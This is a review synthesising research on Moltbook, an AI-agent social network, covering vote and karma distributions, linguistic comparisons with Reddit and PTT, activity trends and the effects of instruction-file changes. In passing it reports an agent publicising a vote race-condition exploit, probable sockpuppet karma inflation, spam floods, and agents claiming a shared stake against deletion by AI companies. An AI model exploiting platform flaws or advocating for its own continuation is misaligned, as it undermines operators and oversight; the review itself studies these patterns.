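Karma roughly matches the upvotes earned by some well-known accounts, as expected, but not those earned by the account with the most karma. According to *The Lobster Tank*, the agent eudaemon_0 had 8,308 karma and 8,022 upvotes on its posts, while agent_smith, the top account, had 235,871 karma and only 53 upvotes.

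The five accounts with the most karma held about 551,000, roughly a sixth of all the karma across the profiles in Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus. The median agent had 1. Upvotes on comments might explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, these five accounts would need to have received nearly two thirds of the comment upvotes in the corpus.

*The Lobster Tank* attributes the excess to a race condition, a bug that lets several requests through before the site records the first. An agent called CircuitDreamer had publicised such a flaw in the voting system. The site also has 39 accounts with names based on agent_smith, which together hold 273,606 karma and probably have one operator. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead call the top karma accounts "externally allocated". Neither source has the individual vote records that would show where the karma came from, but both explanations imply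 that these accounts didn't earn it by posting.

Zerhoudi and colleagues give the karma Gini as 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in others, and the Gini for upvotes per agent as both 0.901 and 0.931. Karma is clearly more concentrated than upvotes if 0.966 and 0.901 are right, but barely more if 0.935 and 0.931 are.

They also find almost no correlation between karma and activity (0.050) or followers (0.001). But a few accounts with huge karma and hardly any posts could hide a relationship among the other accounts. De Marzo and colleagues avoid this problem by using a rank correlation, and find a value of 0.483 between an author's karma and the upvotes on a post. The correlation is partly circular, because upvotes add to karma, but it suggests that karma carries some information for ordinary accounts.

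### Why upvotes lag behind comments

On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on average. On Moltbook, it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues find that

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)<sup>0.79</sup>

and 10<sup>0.79</sup> is 6.2. If posts with 10 comments average 8 upvotes, posts with 100 comments will average about 49, rather than the 80 that Reddit's pattern would give.

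A general reluctance to upvote can't explain this, because it would lower the number of upvotes at every size and leave the exponent at 1. The cause has to be something that changes as discussions grow. De Marzo and colleagues tested four candidates and rejected all of them:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more disapproval, which a count of upvotes would miss. But only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes are downvotes, and subtracting them leaves the exponent at 0.79.
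- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors regardless of the discussion. Karma and followers do predict upvotes, but the effect of discussion size is almost the same after accounting for them. The exponent also stays below 1 among authors with low, medium and high karma.
- **Timing.** Upvotes might stop early while comments continue. After 24 hours, however, posts have 99.4% of the upvotes and 98.3% of the comments that they will have after 72 hours. When the researchers compare posts of the same age, the exponent is about 0.67, even further from 1.
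- **Arguments.** Disputes might produce many comments and little approval. Words of disagreement do become more common in larger discussions, but words of agreement increase faster. The exponent is lower in discussions with more agreement than disagreement (0.754) than in the others (0.809), the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

The appendix with these tests contains some conflicting figures, including two versions of the downvote analysis, but both lead to the same conclusion. The data have only one snapshot per day, so the timing test can't show what happens in the first few hours.

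None of the tests accounts for how many different agents took part. An agent can comment on a post many times but should be able to upvote it only once. If large discussions contain more repeat commenters, upvotes will grow more slowly than comments. The filter for flooded posts wouldn't remove this effect, because a discussion in which 30 agents write 100 varied comments would pass both of the filter's rules. Counting distinct commenters instead of comments would test this explanation.

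### What the votes measure

Agents almost never downvote. Downvotes make up 0.31% of votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data and 0.33% when calculated from Li and colleagues' early counts, compared with the 10% to 20% that Zerhoudi and colleagues report as usual on Reddit. With so few downvotes, a post that agents dislike looks much like one that nobody has read. Votes on comments are even less informative, since 97.3% of comments have no upvotes.

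Two studies find that longer posts get more upvotes. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, posts under 500 characters average 3.0 upvotes and those over 2,000 average 15.8. In *The Lobster Tank*, upvotes rise from 1.5 for the shortest posts to 6.9 for the longest. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, find a correlation of only 0.063 between a post's word count and its upvotes, and conclude from this that content hardly affects votes.

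These results are compatible because upvotes vary widely among posts of the same length. Longer posts get more upvotes on average, but in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, the three length groups account for only about 7% of the variation. The averages also don't show that agents reward careful writing, since spam is often short. Tone seems to matter even less than length. Wieczorek found a correlation of 0.03 between sentiment and upvotes in discussions of science.

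Comment counts predict upvotes better, with a correlation of 0.317 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and 0.64 in Wieczorek's small sample. Visibility probably contributes to the correlation, because a post high in the feed gets more comments and upvotes.

Language models also tend to follow visible popularity. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), 13 models chose among 48 songs. The Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 when the models chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence, and 0.794 under strong social influence. The songs were the same in every condition, so their quality can't explain the increase. Moltbook's feed could have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this by changing the scores that agents see.

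Votes may in turn affect who posts. Feng and colleagues find that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. The agents could be responding to approval, or their owners could be noticing a successful post and setting them to post more often.

### A few authors of identity claims

Concentrated posting can make the habits of a few accounts look like a trait of agents in general. Ten accounts wrote a fifth of the texts that Zerhoudi and colleagues flagged as harmful, and Cha and Kim find that claims about AI agents as a group are even more concentrated.

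Cha and Kim counted a post as a "strong identity claim" if it spoke for AI agents as a category and did at least two of three things: describe a shared situation, contrast agents with others such as humans or AI companies, or say what agents are owed or what threatens them. A post arguing that "we agents" deserve protection from deletion by AI companies would probably qualify, but one about a single agent's memory loss wouldn't.

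One study used a language model to code posts about court rulings, security incidents and new AI models, along with 300 ordinary posts for comparison. The main analysis covers 1,362 posts by 227 authors, of whom only 26 made any of the 78 strong claims. The top two authors wrote 44% of these claims, and the top five wrote 62%. If each claim had come from a random author, about 66 authors would have made at least one, so the small number of claims explains only part of the concentration.

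Cha and Kim conclude that a few prolific authors account for most of agents' apparent tendency to speak as a group in response to legal news. Strong claims appear in 11.9% of posts about legal news, compared with 3.0% of ordinary posts. But one author wrote 46% of the claims about legal news, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when Cha and Kim account for differences between authors. The prolific authors may simply have been instructed to write about the rights of AI. The claims also don't attract extra comments once the news event itself is taken into account.

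The number of claims is less certain than their concentration. A second language model reviewed 50 of the posts labeled as making a strong claim and agreed on only 19 (Cohen's kappa for strong claims was 0.37), so the true rate among ordinary posts may be well below 3%.

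## How the language differs from human social media

Moltbook posts use the words "I", "me" and "my" about a quarter as often as posts in Reddit communities with the same names, even though agents are known for writing about themselves. They also use longer words and almost no slang. These differences could come from the models, since language models write differently from people everywhere, or from the topics, the owners' instructions or the forum itself.

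### Word categories on Moltbook and Reddit

The most detailed comparison is *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026). It compares 73,899 texts from five Moltbook submolts (consciousness, philosophy, offmychest, technology and trading) with 189,838 texts from the subreddits of the same names, all from 27 January to 9 February. Its main tool is LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each of its word lists, which cover categories such as anger or pronouns.

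Cohen's d measures the size of each gap. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual texts vary. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of −1 would mean that a random Reddit text scores higher than a random Moltbook text 76% of the time, and a d of −0.35 would mean that it does so 60% of the time. The table shows some of the largest gaps.

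| Measure | Posts, Moltbook and Reddit | d | Comments, Moltbook and Reddit | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 1.8% and 6.6% | −1.01 | 1.3% and 2.5% | −0.35 |
| Function words | 30.9% and 41.9% | −0.75 | 29.3% and 43.3% | −0.99 |
| Words about the past | 1.2% and 3.2% | −0.72 | 1.1% and 2.5% | −0.40 |
| All pronouns | 8.5% and 13.6% | −0.68 | 8.4% and 13.0% | −0.62 |
| Emotional words | 4.3% and 7.6% | −0.66 | 5.4% and 7.7% | −0.34 |
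| Letters per word | 5.01 and 4.38 | +0.54 | 5.06 and 4.33 | +0.70 |
| Formality (CDI) | 17.0 and 9.3 | +0.51 | 17.1 and 8.5 | +0.58 |
| Reading grade (Coleman–Liau) | 16.1 and 7.5 | +0.37 | 14.1 and 6.8 | +0.59 |

Function words are the small words that hold sentences together, such as "the", "of", "and" and "it". The Categorical Dynamic Index (CDI) is 30 plus the percentages of articles and prepositions, minus the percentages of pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations. Formal explanations score higher than personal stories. The Coleman–Liau grade uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

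Goyal and colleagues call the agents' language emotionally flattened. Negative words are 64% rarer in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts, and positive words are 31% rarer. Chakraborty and colleagues found higher sentiment scores on Moltbook than on Reddit. These results can both be right, because positive words outnumber negative ones by about 3 to 1 in Moltbook posts and 1.6 to 1 in Reddit posts, so a program that weighs one against the other will rate Moltbook as more positive. "Flattened" doesn't describe the comments very well, since exclamation marks are more than three times as frequent in Moltbook comments as in Reddit comments.

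### Busy accounts, community mix and text that isn't prose

Agents that comment in very high volume account for part of the gap between agents and humans in comments. When Goyal and colleagues give every author equal weight, the effect size (d) shrinks from −0.99 to −0.74 for function words and from −0.35 to −0.17 for "I". In posts, the same correction widens both gaps, to −1.03 for function words and −1.19 for "I".

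Token operations may explain part of the gap. A minting command has no "I" and hardly any function words, and a command with no function words would score 30 on the CDI, well above the average for either site. Most agents that post on Moltbook post only such commands, so weighting agents equally gives the commands more influence. But they can't explain the whole gap. Articles are 32% more common in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts, which is hard to reconcile with a sample full of commands, and most minting happens in m/general, which isn't one of the five submolts.

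The mix of communities also affects the comparison. People use r/offmychest for personal confessions, which contain a lot of "I". Goyal and colleagues kept every Reddit text from the two weeks instead of matching the number of texts from each community across the two sites. If r/offmychest makes up a larger share of the Reddit posts than m/offmychest does of the Moltbook posts, part of the largest effect in the table comes from a difference in subject.

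A few odd texts probably inflate the reading grade. The formula is

grade = 0.0588 × L − 0.296 × S − 15.8

where L is the number of letters per 100 words and S the number of sentences per 100 words. A post with Moltbook's average word length and sentence length (16.4 words) would score about 12, not 16.1. Code and long links, which the formula treats as enormous words, would produce that kind of discrepancy. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, found the same distortion in 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, a similar measure based on syllables, their median post has a grade of only 8.7.

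### Vocabulary and the Zipf exponent

The usual measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Published values for Moltbook range from 0.007 to above 0.9, mostly because the ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words repeat.

Brach and colleagues report the lowest ratio of distinct words to total words, 0.007. They treated all the posts in their dataset as one text of 23.2 million words, with a vocabulary of 170,419. They consider the ratio extremely low even for a text of that size, but give no human corpus for comparison. A text of the same length with ten times the vocabulary would still have a ratio of only 0.07. They also found that 43.3% of the distinct words occur just once, which they describe as typical of natural language.

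In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues calculated the ratio of distinct words to total words for each post separately and found that a quarter of posts score 0.923 or higher. They conclude that agents rarely use formulaic phrasing, but note that short posts push the ratio up. A bigger problem is that this method can't detect repetition between posts. A greeting of ten different words gets a perfect score even if an account posts it a thousand times. Goyal and colleagues' comparison of Moltbook and Reddit is more useful because it treats both sites alike. They found almost no difference. Posts score 0.73 on both sites, and comments score 0.86 on Moltbook and 0.88 on Reddit.

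The Zipf exponent describes how fast word frequency falls with rank:

frequency ∝ rank<sup>−s</sup>

English has a Zipf exponent of roughly 1, which means the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Holtz reports an exponent of 1.70 for Moltbook's first days, which would make the tenth word appear about a fiftieth as often. Holtz suggests that agents write more formulaically than people.

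However, an exponent of 1.70 can't hold across the whole vocabulary. If it did, the most common word would make up nearly half of the text, but "the" is only about one word in twenty in ordinary English. The fit must mainly describe the rarer words, where frequency also tends to fall faster in large collections of human text. Holtz takes the human value from the literature, so part of the gap may come from the method. Fitting the same curve to a Reddit sample of the same size would show how much of the gap remains.

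Duplicates, which make up about a third of the messages in Holtz's data, also affect the curve. Copying a few messages thousands of times distorts the exponent, whereas copying every message equally often would leave it unchanged, because all word counts would rise by the same factor. The most copied message alone accounts for at least 2,623 uses of "drowning". One loop, in which an agent keeps repeating "i am so gay", produced about 81,000 repeated word pairs. Token payloads are a less likely cause of distortion, since the data end before the minting surge. Holtz doesn't report the exponent for unique messages, which would show how much the copies matter.

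The phrase "my human" is a clearer difference. Holtz counts 12,026 uses, or about 9.4% of messages, and calls it a cultural norm that emerged on the platform. This count also includes duplicates. The phrase may instead come from Moltbook's skill.md, which suggests that agents write about how they helped their human. Its rarity on human social media is also uninformative, because people have little reason to write it.

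### Judging others behind their backs

Hua and colleagues found gossip in 35.4% of posts on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, compared with 5.8% of Moltbook posts that weren't token operations. A language model classified posts from both sites using the same definition of gossip, with instructions in Mandarin for PTT and in English for Moltbook. The researchers chose PTT rather than Reddit for the comparison because Moltbook copies Reddit's design, and they wanted to avoid mistaking imitation of Reddit for a property of agents.

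Much of the gap depends on public figures. Celebrities and politicians are the targets of 61% of the gossip on PTT, while 65% of Moltbook's is about other agents. When Hua and colleagues exclude human celebrities, the rates fall to 13.8% and 5.3%, and the choice of boards becomes decisive:

| Forum | All gossip | Without human celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| PTT, Boy-Girl (relationships) | 61.0% | 59.6% |
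| PTT, Gossiping | 35.1% | 13.9% |
| PTT, HatePolitics | 76.2% | 9.9% |
| PTT, Stock | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| PTT, C_Chat | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| PTT, NBA | 47.9% | 1.4% |
| Moltbook, without token operations | 5.8% | 5.3% |

Without celebrities, the last four PTT boards have a combined gossip rate of about 4.5%, slightly below Moltbook's. Moltbook's rate is a little inflated by comparison, because famous agents still count as targets there. But it means that people's greater interest in gossip about private individuals comes mostly from two boards, one of which is for discussing relationships.

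The replies differ more consistently. At least one reply challenges the original judgement in 65.1% of PTT's gossip threads and 21.3% of Moltbook's. The first relevant reply is a challenge in 26.0% of PTT threads and 6.6% of Moltbook threads, so the gap is not just a result of longer threads having more room for one. PTT threads are still 1.5 to 3.6 times as likely to contain a challenge after correction for labelling errors that human annotators found. The Moltbook figures are based on only 61 threads.

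Language remains a confound throughout. A model may have a different threshold for what counts as a judgement or a challenge in Mandarin than in English, and Taiwanese and English-speaking users may differ in how openly they disagree. The posts also cover different lengths of time, 20 years for PTT and seven weeks for Moltbook.

### Submolts with their own language

Writing style seems to vary between submolts, but the differences are harder to detect when the same agents write in several of them. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of the five communities a text came from, and it was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. A third of the agents wrote in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When the sample was limited to those that wrote in only one community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit.

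Individual agents are also easier to recognise than people. Given ten texts from each of 50 authors, a classifier named the right author 80.0% of the time on Moltbook and 30.4% of the time on Reddit. Templates could contribute to this result and the one for submolts, because reusing one advertisement makes an account very easy to identify, along with any submolt it fills.

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li and colleagues argue that submolts come to have their own language because agents choose ones that suit them, and that agents don't adapt after joining. Besides the newcomers' first posts, described earlier, they examined agents active in at least 10 of 18 weeks. In the 12 submolts where posts as a whole became significantly more alike, the posts of these long-term members showed no significant trend towards becoming more alike. Agents whose posts were closer to the submolt's average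 also stayed longer, but only by about two days (3.69 weeks compared with 3.40).

This makes slow adaptation unlikely, but agents could still be writing to suit a submolt from their first post. One of the paper's checks fits this explanation well. Among 1,237 agents with generic profiles such as "An autonomous agent powered by AI", first posts matched the chosen submolt better than a random one. Either these agents had more specific instructions than their profiles show, or they wrote to suit the submolt. The researchers acknowledge that they can't see the instructions.

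It is also unclear whether submolts are growing apart. Their vocabularies diverged in this study, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the average distance between submolts' post titles fell towards the end of July. Both findings could be true if agents used increasingly specialised words to discuss increasingly similar subjects. More likely, the findings differ because of how submolts were selected and because the vocabulary study had small weekly samples.

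### Words that last without settling

Some words that agents coined have spread widely. "Crustafarian", a follower of a religion invented on Moltbook, reached more than 80 submolts and 521 agents. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the meanings of words on Moltbook settle as they do in human communities. They trained separate word embeddings for each of eight weeks, which position each word according to the words used around it that week, and measured how far each word moved from one week to the next.

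Words moved an average of 0.226 per week on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, and 0.111 per month on PTT. About 11 of a word's 25 nearest neighbours remained the following week on Moltbook, compared with 14 on Reddit. The neighbours of "moltspay" changed from payment services to command-line tools. Some of this movement reflects more variable word use on Moltbook rather than change over time, because its words still moved more than usual when the researchers shuffled text between weeks.

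The paper's central claim is about memory. For the 200 words that moved most, it correlates the size of each movement with the size of the next. The average correlation is 0.167 on Moltbook, 0.313 on Reddit and 0.622 on PTT, and only Moltbook's is no higher than random ordering would produce. Lin and colleagues suggest that conversations on Moltbook don't update the models behind the agents, so each week's usage starts afresh. (A smaller analysis of Chirper.ai points the same way.)

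The evidence for the missing memory is weak. Eight weeks give only seven movements per word, and correlations from such short series are unreliable. When the researchers cut the longer PTT and Reddit series to seven values, the average correlations dropped to 0.039 and 0.021, both lower than Moltbook's. They also compared Moltbook with the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a new subreddit. Its correlation of 0.082 was also lower than Moltbook's but was statistically significant, which they take to mean that being new doesn't by itself explain Moltbook's result. However, r/vibecoding grew from 25 texts in its first week to 644 in its sixth. Embeddings become less noisy with more text, and a steady fall in noise would create a correlation even if no meaning changed. The evidence for larger weekly movement on Moltbook is stronger.

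### Models, subjects, instructions or the forum

Each comparison rules out some explanations and leaves others.

| Study | Human comparison | What it controls for | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Reddit, same two weeks | Forum design, period, community names | Models, instructions, mix of subjects |
| Holtz | Published values for English | Little | Fitting method, duplicates |
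| Hua and colleagues | PTT, 2004 to 2024 | Public threads, definition of gossip | Language, period, choice of boards |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | Reddit in 2008 | Age of the platform, forum design | Era, link-sharing |
| Lin and colleagues | Reddit and PTT | Language and weekly slices (Reddit only) | Age of the platform, changing volume |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Reddit threads from before ChatGPT | Starting post, absence of Moltbook | A single language model |

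*Attraction, Not Adaptation* has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would sort themselves into communities in the same way.

Subject alone probably doesn't explain the differences in style. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier on four of their five communities, and it could distinguish Moltbook from Reddit in the fifth with 89% to 95% accuracy. Subject does affect the size of the gap, though. They also compared the average contexts in which the two sites use 15 key terms per community. These were far apart in offmychest (a cosine distance of 0.345) but close in consciousness (0.077). Agents may have learned to discuss consciousness from the same kind of philosophical text that shapes the Reddit discussions.

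Chakraborty and colleagues provide the best test of the models' influence, because their simulated agents never used Moltbook. They also measured how similar the comments in a thread were to one another, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.541 for the generic agent and 0.225 for people. A language model can therefore produce discussion much more uniform than people's without Moltbook's timers, votes or instruction files. The differences in pronouns and function words have not been tested this way, because Goyal and colleagues had no sample of ordinary model-written text.

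Instructions also affect how varied the comments are. When the same model wrote as a range of personas, similarity fell to 0.458, about a quarter of the way to the human level. Moltbook's comments were more varied than the personas' but less varied than people's, as expected from a mixture of models and owners.

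## Activity and content over the first eight months

Moltbook grew for about two weeks and then shrank. De Marzo and colleagues found that about 124,000 agents were active in the peak week, roughly two thirds of all the agents that wrote anything over the eight months. Weekly active agents later fell to less than a tenth of that peak. By early October 2026, agents were making about 10,000 posts a day.

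### From surge to plateau

In Ayan's corpus, comments peaked on 5 February and posts peaked four days later, during the minting surge, when 96% of the 371,221 new posts were token operations and 73,750 agents posted for the first time. Half of the comments in the 61-day corpus date from the first nine days, while half of the posts date from the first 16.

Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded only half as many comments on their busiest day, and their crawl seems to have missed much of the surge. Their count of daily active agents peaks at 33,790 on 11 February, less than half the number of newcomers Ayan found on 9 February.

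A security breach interrupted the early growth. According to Li, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and restarted on 3 February. De Marzo and colleagues found that comments stopped but agents kept posting, so the shutdown may have been partial. At the restart, Moltbook cancelled every agent's login credentials, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

Most of the decline in posting was over by the end of April. Gautam and colleagues report a median of 20,421 posts a day for March and the first half of April, and Cha and Kim's count for the two weeks from 19 April averages about 13,500 a day. The difference between the Observatory Archive's total in mid-April and De Marzo and colleagues' total in October is about 1.57 million posts, or 9,000 a day. Because De Marzo and colleagues' crawler missed about 15% of new posts from June onward, the true average was probably just above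 10,000, about the same as the rate in October.

Conversation seems to have declined earlier than total activity. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 32,644 authors between 27 January and 6 February after spam was filtered out, but only 6,926 between 10 and 16 February. The second period is four days shorter, and the paper's crawl probably missed some posts. For 9 February, it has about 6,100 posts after filtering, while Ayan has 14,737 conversational posts. But the drop would still be large if the second period had twice as many authors as reported, and it happened just as minting accounts pushed the total number of active agents to its peak.

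In Chen and colleagues' data, the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first period to 8.3 between 7 and 9 February, and then to 1.7. The medians, calculated from the ratios they report, were about 4, 4 and 0. The typical post got about as many comments in the second period as in the first, so the early drop in the average came from the largest threads. This fits Li's finding that four flooding accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened. The later drop was more general, with more than half of the posts in the third period getting no comments.

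### How a changing mix alters an average

By March, agents were making about as many conversational posts a day as transactional ones, according to Ayan. Conversation's share of posts had therefore risen from 4% on 9 February to about half, because minting collapsed. Agents made fewer conversational posts than before, about 10,000 on a typical day in March (half of that day's posts) compared with 14,737 on 9 February.

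Minting continued, though. The two largest minting submolts have 412,215 posts in Ayan's corpus, which ends on 29 March, and 498,448 in the Observatory Archive, which ends 16 days later. The difference works out to about 5,400 posts a day, or 3,400 if Ayan's crawl missed the same share of posts in these submolts as elsewhere.

A shift like this changes average sentiment just as it changes the average comment rate, even if every agent behaves as before. Gautam and colleagues gave each post a sentiment score by averaging the results of VADER and a similar program, TextBlob. The mean over all posts is 0.124. Suppose that token operations always score 0 and make up 62.8% of posts, as in Ayan's corpus. Conversational posts must then average 0.124 / 0.372 = 0.33. If that average never changes, the daily figure for the whole site still does:

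- On a day with 96% token operations, it is 0.04 × 0.33 = 0.01.
- On a day with equal numbers of both, it is 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17.

A chart of these figures would make agents appear more positive after 9 February. The real daily averages settled between 0.13 and 0.21 from late February, which is what a roughly equal mix of 0 and 0.33 would give. In the first two weeks they ranged from −0.04 to 0.46. No mix of those two values can produce either extreme, so the tone of the posts must also have varied. Spam campaigns are one likely reason, since thousands of copies of one slogan can dominate a day's posts.

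Average post length and tone can also change when some agents leave. Chen and colleagues found that the median post grew from 486 to 678 characters between their first and second periods, and that comments became more positive as activity fell. They suggest that casual participants left first and committed ones stayed. If so, both measures could have risen without any agent changing how it wrote. Comparing only the agents that were active in every period would test this.

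### Early patterns that lasted

De Marzo and colleagues first published their analysis in February, based on 12 days of data, and repeated it in October with eight months of data.

| Property | Up to 8 February | Up to 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of upvotes with the number of comments (exponent) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Decline of comment growth with a post's age (exponent) | close to −1 | −1.23 |
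| Subscribers per submolt (power-law exponent) | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Comments per post (power-law exponent) | 1.72 | 2.22, but a lognormal fits better |
| Distribution of discussion depth | one peak | two peaks |

The relationship between upvotes and comments barely changed. The distribution of subscribers kept its general shape, although its exponent rose.

Comments per post fit a power law in February, but over eight months the tail looks lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the comment counts roughly follow a bell curve. The February exponent of 1.72 was within Reddit's range, which De Marzo and colleagues cited as a similarity between agents and people. With an exponent below 2, the average number of comments would never settle, because ever larger threads would keep pulling it up as more data came in. A lognormal tail falls off more and more steeply, so giant threads are rarer than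 the early fit predicted, and the average settles.

Attention decay, the slowing of a post's comment growth with age, was more stable. With an exponent of −1, a thread grows by the same percentage each time its age doubles, so it keeps growing indefinitely. If the exponent is steeper, such as −1.23, the thread eventually levels off.

The change from "close to −1" to −1.23 probably comes from how it was measured, because the curve hardly differs from month to month. The curve stayed nearly the same while the number of active agents fell tenfold and many of them were replaced, so it is unlikely to depend on particular agents or on how many there are. The site's design may explain it, since a feed that favours new posts would draw attention away from older ones whoever was reading.

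### Six changes to the instruction files

Moltbook repeatedly rewrote the files that tell agents how to use the site, and Zerhoudi and colleagues treat these changes as natural experiments. They found six changes in archived copies from 30 January to 5 March, and compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it, or four days for the last.

| Date | Change | Before and after |
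|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median time to first comment: 36.2 and 51.2 seconds. Posts with a comment: 90.1% and 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new submolt | First-day actions per new agent: 32.91 and 3.96 |
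| 14 February | No crypto promotion in m/general | Crypto posts a day in m/general: 24,055 and 4,167. Share of m/general: 40.5% and 35.7% |
| 25 February | Puzzles to solve before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts a day: 12,176 and 31,629. Crypto share of m/general: 15.1% and 53.1% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that puts answering replies first | Posts a day: 33,868 and 17,616 |

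Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work immediately, but that agents ignore a recommendation in a reference file until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist they fetch at each heartbeat. This is plausible, since a server can refuse a fourth post but can't force an agent to upvote. However, their figures support the conclusion much less strongly than they appear to.

### The new-agent limits and the crypto rule

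First-day actions fell by 88% after the new-agent limits took effect, but the limits can't account for most of the drop. If "actions" means posts and comments, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the average newcomer's first-day comments fell from 29.1 to 0.4. At that average, at most 2% of newcomers can have reached the limit of 20 comments, so something else kept the others from commenting.

The average number of first-day posts fell only slightly, from 3.78 to 3.57. Since this is still above the new limit of three, either Moltbook did not enforce the limit on every newcomer or the paper's first day is not the same 24 hours that the limit covers.

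A better explanation is that a different kind of agent was joining. The limits came one day before the peak of the minting surge, and people who set up accounts to mint tokens have no reason to make them comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 24,478 new agents in the week before the limits and 68,629 in the week after. Comparing only newcomers that wrote conversational posts would remove much of the effect of this change.

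The crypto rule seems to have had a small effect at most. Crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The total number of posts in m/general, calculated by dividing the number of crypto posts by their share, fell from about 59,400 a day to 11,700. Non-crypto posts therefore fell from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, or 79%, although the rule didn't apply to them. The ratio of crypto to non-crypto posts fell by 18%.

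Moltbook was also removing posts. Chen and colleagues crawled the site on 9 and 16 February and found that 57,093 posts from the first crawl were missing from the second. Of these, 86.8% contained minting keywords, and 51,019 dated from 9 February, in the "before" week for the crypto rule. The number of minting posts in any corpus covering these days may therefore depend on whether it was crawled before the deletions.

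### The puzzles and the new checklist

Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the verification puzzles a failure, because posts, spam and crypto all increased after 25 February. Their own figures allow a more favourable reading. The share of posts that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share still pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. In posts per day, this means:

- Verified posts rose from about 7,300 to 8,700.
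- Pending posts rose from about 3,500 to 21,100.

About nine tenths of the extra posts were pending. If Moltbook hid pending posts, as its instructions stated, the puzzles kept most of the surge from readers, who saw only a modest increase. The spam and crypto figures include the hidden posts, so they don't measure what readers saw. It is also unclear when verification began, because most posts from the week before 25 February are marked as verified. Either Moltbook was checking posts before it updated the file, or it marked the older posts later.

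The number of posts then fell by 48% around the time of the new checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the checklist's instruction not to post just because some time has passed. But they date the checklist to about 1 March and split the data at 5 March, when the archived copy appears. If the earlier date is right, more than half of the week they count as "before" came after the change. That week was also unusually busy. Even after the drop, agents made 17,616 posts a day, 45% more than before 25 February, so the drop may be the end of the previous surge.

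The checklist's most explicit new step, which made answering replies to one's own posts the first priority, had no visible effect. The share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the change needed more time, but that is hard to reconcile with their argument that agents fetch the checklist every half hour and do whatever it lists.

Upvoting also became an explicit step. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite as support, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

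### Testing the causal claim

None of the six comparisons has a control group, and activity on the site was changing quickly anyway. Four of the changes fall within the same two weeks as the outage, the peak in comments, the minting surge and the mass deletion. The windows also overlap, because each covers seven days on either side of a change. The week after the new heartbeat interval includes the new-agent limits, and the week after the puzzles includes the new checklist.

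The median time to a first comment rose after the heartbeat interval became shorter, although more frequent visits should have reduced it. The heartbeat probably had little effect, since accounts that watch the site continuously seem to write most of the fastest comments. Minting alone could explain the fall in the share of posts with a comment, from 90.1% to 32.0%. If 90.1% of conversational posts still got a comment and token operations got one 8.2% of the time, as in Ayan's data, a minting share of 71% would produce the whole drop.

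The division into hard limits and advice is also doubtful. Zerhoudi and colleagues list the crypto rule as a content filter, but the rule they found is a request in skill.md that agents not post such content. The line about not posting just because time has passed is advice too, yet they credit it with the largest drop in posts. They also give two different explanations for authors who never return to their threads, a missing step in the checklist in one passage and the language models themselves in another.

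The same data allow better comparisons. The new-agent limits didn't apply to agents more than a day old, and the crypto rule didn't apply outside m/general, so those older agents and the posts outside m/general could serve as natural control groups. Repeating each calculation for dates without a rule change would show how often a week on Moltbook differs this much from the one before. Moltbook could run an even better test by giving a new checklist to a random half of its agents.

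### How many agents stopped

Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments (49,891 of 53,809) had stopped by the end of the 40 days studied, meaning they had done nothing in the last two days. The paper also gives a figure of 96.5% without defining it. The higher figure would make sense if it included agents with fewer than five posts and comments, since nearly all of those would count as stopped.

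Two days is a short cut-off, since an active agent that posts exactly once every four days has a 50% chance of counting as stopped. The comparison with Reddit, where 50% to 60% of new users stay beyond their first week, is also uneven. An agent that joined Moltbook in January and posted daily until 6 March would count as a dropout, but a Reddit user with the same history would count as retained.

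The longer record confirms that few agents stayed active. A tenfold fall from 124,000 leaves at most 12,400 active agents a week, less than 7% of all agents that ever wrote anything.

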